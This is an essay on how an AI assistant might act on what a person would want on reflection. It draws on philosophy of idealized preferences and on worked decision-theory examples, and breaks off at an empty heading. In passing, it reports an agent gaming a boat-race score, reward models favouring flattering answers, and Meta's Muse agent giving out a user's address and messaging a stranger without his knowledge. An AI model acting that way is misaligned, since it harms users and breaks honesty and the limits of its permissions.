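# How an AI should act when it is unsure what a person would want on reflection

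## What does it mean to serve what a person would want on reflection?

An AI system that works on a person's behalf can aim at what the person says they want now, or at what they would want after some specified improvement, such as more information, more time to think or clearer thinking. Wants of the second kind are called idealized preferences. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes something good for a person. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them, adopted the idea because literal obedience kept going wrong. But nobody can observe what a person would want on reflection, and an honest attempt to work it out often ends with several answers.

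In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who faces two closed boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. A friend knows that it is in B.

If the friend hands over box A, he does what Fred asked but doesn't help him. As Yudkowsky described it, Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box and will wish he had chosen B, a choice he would not have regretted. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called Fred's request his "decision" and what Fred wants in the deeper sense his "volition".

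Fred asks for box A, but he wants the diamond, which is in box B. What he would want after long reflection is a separate question, and the example hardly addresses it, because learning where the diamond is would change his choice of box but not his goal. Suppose a year of thought would leave Fred indifferent to diamonds. A friend who gives him box B would then serve his current goal but not what he would want on reflection. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of study, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them.

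Knowing what Fred would want also does not settle what to do. The friend could tell him, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Only some of these leave the decision with Fred. For people helping people, Yudkowsky held to a strict rule that the helper should not go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept his decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky wanted this rule because he thought people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wants and too fond of meddling for other people's good. He thought machines called for different precautions.

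### Where the idea comes from

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a person's good cannot just be whatever he desires, because he may be disappointed once he has it. Sidgwick considered a better definition, which was what the person would desire if he could foresee all the consequences of every course open to him and feel them fully in imagination. But some ways of living change what people want. A man may sink into the life of a contented pig and never regret it, so the absence of regret afterwards proves little. Sidgwick therefore tied the test to what the man would desire now, before any such change, with all the possible lives in view. AI raises the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, nobody can tell a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they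 want.

In 1979 Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, turned the test into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, without the influence of praise, rewards or the speaker's prestige. A desire that survives counts as rational. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, pointed out the awkward result that an alcoholic's craving counts as rational if no fact can change it. Brandt knew that some desires learned early in life would resist the procedure, and he accepted that they would count as rational. Information is therefore limited as a cure, because it may not change the desires a person most wants to lose.

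Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which opens with his 1986 essay on the subject, instead asked what a person's better-informed self would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place. This differs from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. For example, he would not need a guidebook, because he already knows what it says, but he would want Lonnie to carry one.

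The philosopher David Enoch questioned why a person's improved self should have any authority over her actual one. It makes sense to clean a watch, because the time does not depend on the watch and a clean one tracks it better. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there is no independent fact for improved desires to track, and the improvement looks arbitrary. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information shows the person what she is choosing. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream rinses her mouth between flavours, which is sensible even if nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so the marriage she longs for is not the one she would get. The reply works well for facts about the options, but it is less clear that it covers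 changes in the person's character, where reflection alters what she cares about as well as what she knows. Those changes are also the hardest for anyone else to predict.

An assistant can avoid some of this dispute by treating idealized preferences as good evidence of what will serve the person, whether or not those preferences are what makes anything good.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

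AI researchers came to idealized preferences largely by ruling out the alternatives. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we "really desire". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, traces the reasoning that followed. A machine that obeys instructions to the letter can give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Developers trained an AI agent, for example, to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following a person's intentions is better, but people can also form intentions without knowing the relevant facts.

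The AI could instead infer what a person prefers from her behaviour. Gabriel listed several problems with this. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, people choose things that harm them, and people who have had little learn to want little. One response is to use informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if she were rational and informed. Gabriel saw problems with this too. Somebody must design how the AI corrects for mistakes in the evidence, and a well-informed person can still want something cruel or self-destructive.

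The usual way of training an AI can favor what people approve of over what they would want on reflection. Developers show people several outputs from an AI, record which they prefer, and use these records to train a reward model, which scores the AI's outputs. They then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. The reward model therefore learns what people approve of in the moment. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argued that users say they value accuracy and honesty in an AI but then reward the answer that agrees with them. Clicks have a similar defect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may follow a link without gaining anything from it or showing what she values. Kazeev and Phan concluded that an AI should be required to be accurate and honest whatever raters reward. This requirement helps little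 when every option is honest and lawful and the AI must work out which one suits the person.

Some developers now include the distinction in their models' instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from her final goals and long-term wellbeing. It counts reliance on the AI as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. But Anthropic also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. These instructions can conflict, and the company leaves the model to judge how to balance them.

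### Assistants that act

When AI systems only wrote text, a wrong guess about someone's deeper wants usually did little harm, because the person read the answer and could ignore it. Personal agents remove that step. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user opens to them, and on 2 December 2026 the company extended them to its $20-a-month subscription, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises help "before you ask". In one example, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people would object to that, even on reflection. But help that comes before a request always rests on a guess about what the person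 would want.

Such guesses already go wrong. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him online. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse used Robb's account to message him that Robb was there. Robb knew nothing of this, according to Sataua (2026) in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear at the time whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization that Robb had already given. The answer affects who is to blame, but either way Muse did something that Robb would have refused after a few seconds' thought, so this was a box-A failure.

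### Utility, credence and the house

Harder cases need a few terms from decision theory. A utility is a number for how good an option is according to one set of preferences. A credence is the probability that an agent gives to something. Go back to the boxes, and suppose now that Fred's friend is unsure where the diamond is, with a credence of 0.8 that it is in B. Give the diamond a utility of 10 and an empty box 0. The expected value of an option, also called its mean, is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by credence:

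- Box B: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Box A: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

The variance measures how far the possible utilities lie from that mean. It is the average squared distance from the mean, calculated with the same weights. For box B, this is 0.8 × (10 − 8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 8)² = 16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it in the same units as the utilities. It is 4 for both boxes, so the friend's choice depends only on the means.

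Fred's friend is unsure about a box, but an assistant may have all the facts about the options and still be unsure about the person. The following example and its numbers are invented. Mara has inherited a house, which she can sell, rent out or keep as it is. A buyer has made an offer and expects an answer tonight, and Mara has told her AI assistant, which can write from her email account, to deal with it. From its records about her, the assistant arrives at three candidates, which are sets of preferences she might hold after reflection. Under candidate A, she mostly wants to be free of the house. Under B, she sees the house as part of her family, and selling it would be a lasting loss. Under C, she cares about a steady income.

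| Option | A (credence 0.55) | B (credence 0.30) | C (credence 0.15) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | −20 | 4 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| Rent out | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Keep | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The mean for selling is 0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × (−20) + 0.15 × 4 = 0.1. Its variance is 0.55 × 9.9² + 0.30 × 20.1² + 0.15 × 3.9², or about 177, so its standard deviation is 13.3. The same calculation gives variances of 0.9 for renting out and 13.4 for keeping.

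Selling is the best choice under candidate A, keeping under B, and renting out under C. Yudkowsky's term for this is spread, which means that several candidates lead to different choices. He distinguished it from muddle, where a person's wants contradict each other, and from distance, which is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now what she would want on reflection. If the assistant acts on the most likely candidate, it sells and accepts a 30 per cent chance that Mara would bitterly regret it. Renting out has by far the best mean across the candidates and hardly varies between them, although it is the best choice only under the least likely one.

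The case for finding a tenant relies on means that make sense only if ten points under A measure the same amount of good as ten points under B, which the table assumes. The credences also need a basis, and a small shift in them can matter. With B at 0.10 and A at 0.75, selling would have a mean of 6.1 and renting out 6.2. Mara also may not have a reflective view about the house to discover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) stresses that preferences in new situations tend to take shape during reflection, and she has never inherited a house before.

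The assistant could accept the offer, look for a tenant or leave the house as it is. It could also ask Mara a question before it answers the buyer, or hand the whole decision back to her. What should it do tonight?

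## Why does reflection give more than one answer?

Mara's assistant gives its three candidates credences of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The spread may exist only because the assistant knows too little about her. But it might remain even for an observer who knew everything about her, in which case reading more of her emails won't help.

One source of uncertainty is ignorance. Suppose Mara told her sister on the phone last week that she never wants to enter the house again, and a year of thought would only make her surer. Her reflective view already exists as candidate A, and her sister could report it. The assistant is unsure because it did not hear the call.

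Chance is a different reason why reflection can give more than one answer. Suppose Mara's conclusion depends on whether a pipe bursts in January. If it does, she comes to see the house as a burden, and otherwise she spends Easter there and can't let it go. Even a friend who knew her perfectly would have to guess which conclusion she would reach, because the friend wouldn't know whether the pipe would burst.

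The order in which she considers the arguments can also change her decision, even if she eventually considers them all. If she reads the surveyor's report first, she has already planned how to spend the money from the sale by the time she finds her grandmother's letters. The letters make her sad, but she still sells. If she finds the letters first, she decides to keep the home and treats the report as a list of repairs.

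The assistant also has to decide what "on reflection" means. A week with the accounts and a financial adviser might leave Mara wanting a steady income, which is candidate C. A week of living in the house might leave her wanting candidate B. Both give her more information and more time, and nobody has told the assistant which one counts as reflection.

There may also be no single answer to discover. Even if Mara knew every fact, she may still have to decide whether she is someone who stays tied to the place her family came from. If nothing about her today settles that, and neither decision would be a mistake, then both A and B are open to her.

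### Spread, muddle and distance

In Yudkowsky's example, a person's volition has spread if she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, rather than being certain to want one or certain not to. He allowed the 30 per cent to come from quantum randomness, from facts that nobody happens to know, or from calculations too long for anyone to finish. Spread describes how unpredictable her answer is, whatever the cause, so it covers both Mara's phone call and her pipe. Yudkowsky called his three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

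Muddle is a separate problem, in which a person would be unhappy with either outcome. For example, she would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain indignantly if she didn't. Mara is muddled if she would resent selling the house as a betrayal of her family and resent keeping it as a burden. The assistant could predict both reactions perfectly and still not know which option she wants. The three candidates in the house example are not muddled, because each of them ranks the options consistently.

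Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person. It also reflects how firm the steps leading to that answer were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Mara could probably understand any of her three candidates in a few minutes, so her case has a lot of spread and very little distance. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop rather than guess when spread and muddle grew too large, so for him the difference affected what the AI should do.

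Yudkowsky also noticed that a person's wish to be better can increase or reduce the spread. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of smaller decisions. If Mara is unsure whether she wants to be closer to her family, this affects what she does with the house, where she works and how she spends her holidays. In Yudkowsky's opposite case, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but if he were a nicer person he would predictably move to Australia. That removes the spread, but the answer is one he wasn't considering. Similarly, a Mara who felt less guilty would perhaps give the house to the cousin who grew up in it, an option that isn't in the assistant's table.

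### Preferences that a person does not have yet

Each candidate describes a Mara who doesn't exist yet and may never exist. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong showed why this is awkward in *Models of preferences in distant situations*. His example is a person, X, who is not poor. If X were poor, X would put spending ahead of saving, but X currently believes that saving should come first in that situation. X might also think that a poor person should ask their personal accountant for a savings plan. An AI can ignore that belief because it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like.

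The other two preferences conflict, and neither is clearly the real one. The prediction describes a preference that X doesn't hold. It may also depend on how X became poor, since medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and one bad investment could each leave X wanting different things. But if the AI goes by what X believes now, X may later be bound by the wishes of a past self who didn't understand the situation. Mara may feel sure today that she would be a relaxed landlord, but after two years she could love or hate letting the house, depending largely on whether the first tenant paid.

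An AI can also affect which route the person takes. Armstrong did not want an AI to shape the preferences it would later maximize, and Mara's assistant could do that just by choosing which papers to show her first. He hoped for a method that would give an acceptable result whichever of X's preferences it favored. He thought that if a person's preferences about some strange future stay ambiguous, that might be a reason to avoid that future.

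Armstrong's X has one set of preferences at a time, but Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, in *The self-unalignment problem*, doubted that people do. They described a person as several parts that have different goals but share one view of the world, plus some mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

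Their examples show how an AI can go wrong by following either of the first two meanings. If someone asks for help being more productive at work, an AI that serves the mechanism's output might make them stop caring about friends, family and sport. An AI that serves the parts might be asked to book a nice holiday for two, work out that the user secretly wants to leave her partner, and choose somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

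If Kulveit and Hadshar are right, candidates A and B may both be present in Mara tonight, as a part that longs to be rid of the house and a part that can't bear to lose it. A credence of 0.55 in A is then strange, because A and B aren't rival guesses about a single fact. More thinking might also change the balance between the parts. Kulveit and Hadshar worried that some bargaining schemes would favor parts whose values are easy to compute, since those parts could put more effort into understanding the world. The assistant could instead ask what Mara wants to want, but Kulveit and Hadshar suspected that this question also has many stable answers, possibly infinitely many.

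### Why idealize at all, and how?

It would be easier to choose a procedure if everyone agreed on what idealizing is for. Enoch challenged subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for her, to explain why they idealize those desires. Her actual desires are the natural ones to use, but they often give obviously bad answers. Idealized desires give better answers, but Enoch thought a theory needs more support than that, because many different theories could give the right answers. People clean a watch so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Subjectivists can't give the same kind of reason for idealizing desires, because they think that what is good for a person does depend on her desires. Enoch allowed that they could answer the challenge by admitting that their theory revises our ordinary idea of value. Sobel pointed out that many subjectivists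 had always meant their theories as revisions.

Sobel replied that information shows a person what she is really choosing. He also denied that a subjectivist has to start from actual desires. A visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't find the desires she forms on their advice alien to her. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey later argued that both critics and defenders had overlooked how much the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can differ.

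The dispute matters to an assistant because each reason for idealizing favors some procedures over others. If Sobel is right, the assistant can check whether a procedure would give Mara a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. A week in the house or an hour with an experienced landlord would do that. A course that trained her to care less about possessions would not, so it would need some other justification.

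This check still leaves much unsettled. In earlier work, Sobel doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every possible life, because having some experiences makes it impossible to find out what others would be like without them. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a given kiss would be like as a first one. Similarly, once Mara has lived through losing the house, she can't find out what keeping it would be like if she had never lost it. She has to have the experiences in some order, so requiring full information raises the problem of order again.

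The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idealizing view but thinks its problems go deeper. He imagined a robot called Clippy with a slot that holds its one goal, to make paperclips. An engineer could make Clippy much cleverer and better informed without changing the slot, but nobody would need to idealize Clippy to learn its values, because they could read the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of wants, habits and beliefs that an idealizing procedure is supposed to turn into coherent values. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved the person's values.

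Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Today he would call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say that his idealized self should have read it.

Reflection can give more than one answer even with full information, a standard that seems neutral because it doesn't refer to what the person happens to care about. One person could develop into several fully informed beings who disagree, depending on what each learned first. Facts also don't determine how much weight an elegant principle should have against a strong intuition. And a fully informed being would need a mind so enormous that it might be unable to explain its values to the person it came from.

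The procedure could instead follow the person's current views about how to reflect. People are often torn about that too, and Carlsmith saw no good reason why views about method should overrule everything else a person cares about. Those views may also be mistaken. Correcting them by asking which procedure the person would choose after idealization is circular, because we would first have to know which idealization to use. Requiring the idealized person to endorse the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, since brainwashing can also make a person endorse it. We can always add another round of checking, and then someone to check the checkers, but there is no natural place to stop.

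Carlsmith worries that fully accepting this view could make a person passive. She believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, that means doing whatever she would do in exactly her current position. She can't find out what that is by waiting, so at some point she has to choose without copying anybody. He concluded that people partly create their values through such choices, and that hypothetical selves are advisers whom a person may follow or ignore. Even if every procedure led to the same self, she could still reject it.

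This seems right about some of what Mara has to decide, though it is easy to take too far. Her choice doesn't determine whether the roof leaks. Carlsmith also accepted that idealized selves can agree about a lot even when they disagree about a lot, and that hardly any of his own would devote themselves to eating bricks. Similarly, none of Mara's candidates would want the assistant to take half the market price. But the assistant can't use prediction to find a part of the answer that won't exist until Mara chooses.

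### Does careful reflection converge?

Perhaps most of the differences between answers would disappear if people reflected long and carefully enough. Many changes of mind come from learning facts, and the facts about a house are the same whichever order Mara learns them in, so different procedures might end in roughly the same place. But betting on this is risky for an assistant, because if reflection doesn't converge, a person with firm convictions today loses something when an arbitrary process replaces those convictions. Some argue that the bet is safe because, without convergence, no answer is better than another, but they overlook this loss.

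In *CEV*, an earlier post, Armstrong argued that more extrapolation makes agreement harder. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbors in much the same way. Ideology has little influence on whether they are polite, but more on how they vote. If they could redesign the universe, it would decide nearly everything, and one person's paradise would be another's hell. One reply to the post was that these differences come from thinking in the abstract. If the AI modeled each of them as expecting the concrete results and having to live in them, much of the ideology would disappear. Both points are about differences between people, so they apply only loosely to a single person. Still, they give some reason for optimism about the house, which is much closer to treating a neighbor than to designing a universe.

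Simulations offer a more direct test. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) studied a computer model of how someone adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. One of his examples starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone fits the first and third judgments, but it forbids diverting the trolley. The reasoner can give up the judgment about diverting the trolley or look for another principle.

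The program scores each combination of judgments and principles with a weighted sum:

Z = 0.55 × A + 0.35 × S + 0.10 × F

A simulated reasoner scores each adjustment to its principles and judgments by a weighted combination of how well the principles account for the judgments, how much the principles cover relative to their number, and how close the judgments have stayed to the original ones. In the trolley example, the weights lead it to keep its principle and give up its judgment about the trolley. When adjustments tie, the program picks one at random, so a single starting point can lead to several endpoints. Freivogel generated 13,000 random structures of arguments and ran two starting points through each. Reflection increased agreement but didn't produce a unique result, and he concluded that the method allows more than one answer, but not just any answer.

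Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated reasoners who meet new cases one at a time. When an intuition about a case clashes with a principle, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions. In their example, Tweedledum and Tweedledee start out identical and run into the same clash, but one ignores his intuition and the other changes his principle. Both have used the method of reflective equilibrium correctly, but their views risk diverging from then on.

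In the simulations, such reasoners tended to diverge, although each reached an equilibrium of its own. They could diverge even when they had the same intuitions and starting principles and handled conflicts in similar ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that when real communities agree, it is largely because their members talk to each other.

These results are compatible, because agreement can rise substantially and still leave many endpoints. The simulations also differ in what the reasoners can see. Freivogel's reasoners have the whole set of sentences from the start. Mara is more like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reasoners, because she will find the letters, the report and the first tenant's complaints one at a time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also warned against comparing the underlying models directly. We can't tell from either study how likely a real person is to diverge, but they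 do show that Mara could reflect faultlessly twice and get two different answers.

A person might also keep acting the same way without ever settling her values. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) models people who choose their own preferences, and represents each person by the weights she gives to different worldviews. In its examples with two worldviews, anyone who fully adopts one stays there. But if someone starts with equal weights, and one of the model's parameters is above one half, she keeps taking the compromise action in every stationary equilibrium. The paper's general theorems allow a mixture to last only if the worldviews' valuations share a maximum. Mara could likewise let the house for twenty years and never find out whether she is an A or a B.

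To test whether real people converge, experimenters could give similar people the same material in random orders and compare their conclusions. They could also vary the procedure, with some people reflecting alone and others in conversation. It would support convergence if the gaps between groups shrank as people reflected for longer, and count against it if the gaps stayed the same or grew. Experimenters could then show people who reached different conclusions each other's reasons and see who changes their mind. Researchers already study people as they reflect, but they can't return a person to her original state and have her reflect again, so they have to compare groups.

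Agreement after reflection would also not be enough to show that an answer is right. Carlsmith imagined machines so blissful that everyone who spends time in them comes to regard them as the highest good. Experimenters would therefore want to know whether people accepted the process of reflection before they went through it, as well as afterwards. For now, it seems plausible that different ways of reflecting would lead to the same answer when a person mostly lacks facts, but there is little evidence that they would when she is deciding what kind of person to be.

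### What more data could settle

Suppose that half the people whose records look like Mara's have debts that the assistant can't see, and that debts make a large difference to where they would end up:

| Mara's finances | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In debt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Not in debt | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Assistant doesn't know | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The bottom row is the average of the two above it and matches the assistant's starting credences. After seeing one bank statement, the assistant would use one of the other rows instead. If Mara is in debt, the spread nearly disappears, because most of it came from the assistant's ignorance. If she isn't, a lot of the spread remains, and more facts about her might reduce it further.

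What looks like chance is often ignorance about something other than the person. For example, the assistant could not learn from facts about Mara whether the pipe will burst, but it might find out from a plumber. When the uncertainty comes from a calculation that nobody can finish, a faster computer would help more than additional data. Neither would resolve uncertainty that comes from true randomness.

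Data can show how much the order and procedure of reflection affect the answer, but not which order or procedure is right. A very good model of Mara might predict that she sells the house if she reads the report first and keeps it if she reads the letters first. The assistant can ask Mara how she wants to think the matter over, but she may be torn or have no view. And if no fact settles what she would want, data can't reveal it until she makes up her mind.

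Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of what an AI should aim at from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. He adds a dynamic problem, which is that the target changes and the AI may cause the change. He concludes that human values don't define a single, fixed target, although he accepts that people can specify one for a narrow task. Mara's case falls somewhere in between, since a bank statement might settle most of it. But the dynamic problem limits how much an assistant can learn by collecting data. If it asks Mara tonight whether her grandmother's letters matter to her, she may go up to the attic and read them before she has seen the surveyor's report.

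## Should the spread be a probability distribution or a set of possibilities?

Mara's assistant has to represent its uncertainty about what she would want on reflection, and how it does so limits what it can do later. It could average the candidate utility functions into one. It could keep them all with their credences, as a probability distribution, or keep them without the credences. It could also keep only a ranking of the options that leaves some pairs unranked.

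| Form | What the assistant stores | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged utility function | Sell 0.1, rent out 6.0, keep 2.4 | Rent out |
| Probability distribution | A, B and C with credences 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 | Renting out has the best mean, but selling could be much better or much worse |
| Set without probabilities | A, B and C | Nothing ruled out |
| Incomplete ranking | No option above any other | Nothing ruled out |

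### Averages and distributions

Averaging produces a clear favourite but hides disagreement between the candidates. Suppose the assistant also works for Tom, who has inherited a similar house, and all three of his candidates assign 0.1 to selling, 6.0 to renting out and 2.4 to keeping. Tom's averages are the same as Mara's, even though one of her candidates assigns 10 to selling and another assigns −20. An assistant that kept only the averages couldn't tell that it has a reason to ask Mara a question but no reason to ask Tom one.

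It also couldn't learn from Mara's bank statement. If the statement shows that she is in debt, candidate A becomes far more likely, and the means are 8.2 for selling, 6.05 for renting out and 0.4 for keeping. If she isn't in debt, the means are −8.0 for selling, 5.95 for renting out and 4.4 for keeping. Selling is the best option in the first case and the worst in the second, and nobody could work that out from the original averages.

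*Full toy model for preference learning* applies a procedure for capturing an agent's contradictory and underdefined preferences in a single utility function. One function is enough if the assistant will maximize expected value and learn nothing more before it acts. Otherwise, it does better to keep the candidate utility functions separate.

A distribution suits ignorance and chance. Mara either had that phone call with her sister or she didn't, and the pipe has some chance of bursting, so a credence has a clear meaning in both cases. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a machine could learn such a distribution. The machine starts with a wide spread of possible utility curves, known as a Gaussian process, and narrows it to fit the person's choices. But they note that choices alone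 can't determine the curve, because any stretching that preserves the order of the options fits the same choices. Stretching can, however, change how the options' averages compare. If candidate B gave selling 4 instead of −20, B would still rank keeping first and selling last, but the mean for selling would rise to 7.3, above the mean for renting out.

Credences are also hard to get from other people's choices. Suppose half of all heirs rank selling first, renting second and keeping third, and the other half rank them in reverse. If a survey asks each heir to compare only two of the options, the answers split evenly for every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked renting first, selling second and keeping third, and the other half the reverse, even though renting would then be the favourite of half the heirs instead of none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general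 proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the distribution of preferences when the people answering differ. Rankings of three or more options are necessary.

### A set without probabilities

Sometimes the assistant has no basis for a credence, as when it doesn't know whether a week with the accounts or a week in the house counts as reflection. A credence of 0.3 that the week in the house is the right procedure doesn't correspond to anything it could observe. But the assistant can still treat the candidates that the two weeks lead to, C and B, as admissible.

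Benavoli and colleagues describe two ways to choose with several utility functions and no weights. The first drops an option if some other option is better under every function. The second keeps only options that are best under at least one function. Neither rule removes anything from Mara's list, because each of her options is best under at least one function. Both would remove selling to the same buyer at half the price, since the full price is better under every function.

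The two rules give different results if the assistant dismisses candidate C. Under the two remaining candidates, selling scores 10 and −20, keeping scores 0 and 8, and renting out scores 6 and 5. The second rule drops renting out because it is neither candidate's favourite, which leaves a choice between selling and keeping. The first rule keeps renting out, which seems better for an assistant looking for something Mara could live with either way.

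A set's main weakness is that a far-fetched candidate counts as much as a likely one. Under either rule, adding candidates can only let more options through, so an assistant that imagined enough candidates would rule out nothing. Whoever decides which candidates are admissible then has to make many of the judgments about likelihood that credences would have expressed. A range of credences is a useful compromise. If the assistant knows only that B's credence is between 0.10 and 0.30, with C fixed at 0.15, renting out has the best mean throughout the range, so the assistant doesn't need a more exact figure.

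### Options that a person can't rank

Candidates A, B and C each rank all three options, and the assistant doesn't know which candidate is right. If Mara's ranking is incomplete, her own preferences don't rank some of the options against each other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work in decision theory that drops the axiom of completeness, which says a person can compare any two options. Several utility functions can then represent her preferences, and one option counts as better than another only if all of them rank it higher.

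This is formally very close to a set of candidates with the first rule, except that Mara now holds all the utility functions at once, so no fact about her could show which one is correct. This form suits someone who hasn't yet decided what kind of person to be, or someone made up of conflicting parts, as Kulveit and Hadshar described.

Do people's preferences really have such gaps, or do people just find some comparisons difficult? *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) examines what it calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than it was. If the two careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would now be better than the one in philosophy, but it doesn't seem to be. On this argument, the original careers are incomparable,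 because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

When neither of two careers seems better, one may still be better without our being able to tell which. Chang answered with a case that ignorance is unlikely to explain. You taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you are the authority on how drinks taste to you. A colleague objected that the memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea, so Chang offered the example of two dresses hanging side by side instead. Someone could accept these examples and still insist that ignorance explains the career case. Chang replied that careful people often conclude, on positive evidence, that neither of two job candidates is more talented, and that anyone who thinks they are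 mistaken should explain why the mistake is so common. This reply is weaker than the examples, because a careful committee can still miss a small difference.

Another objection is that "better" is vague, like "bald". According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), small improvement arguments can't show whether two options are incomparable or whether it is indeterminate which is better. Chang disagrees, but an assistant can leave that dispute open, because more data about Mara wouldn't help in either case. The assistant does need to rule out ignorance, which more data might fix.

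Chang reserves "incomparable" for options that can't be compared at all, and argues that many hard cases involve a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. *Parity, interval value, and choice* includes a proof that parity can't be modeled by giving each option a range of scores and leaving options unranked when their ranges overlap. One difficulty is that such a model can fail to rank more money as better. If selling scores anywhere from 4 to 9, selling for $1,000 more might score from 4.1 to 9.1, and those ranges overlap. Using several utility functions avoids this problem, because each of them gives the higher price a higher score.

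If Mara can't choose between selling and keeping, the assistant could apply the argument by asking whether another $1,000 from the buyer would settle it. If she was indifferent, the extra money should tip her toward selling. If it doesn't, she might still be nearly indifferent but bad at noticing small differences, so the assistant could raise the figure. If $20,000 makes no difference either, near-indifference is a poor explanation for her indecision.

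Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate indifference from conflict by scoring the case for each option separately. A person is indifferent if the two scores add up to very little, as when a runaway trolley must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is in conflict if both scores are high and close together, as when it must hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. Suppose Mara's case for selling has strength 0.45 and her case for keeping 0.40, while her reasons for choosing one estate agent over another have strengths 0.06 and 0.01. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a model that stores only the difference would represent both choices identically.

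### What forced choices teach a learner

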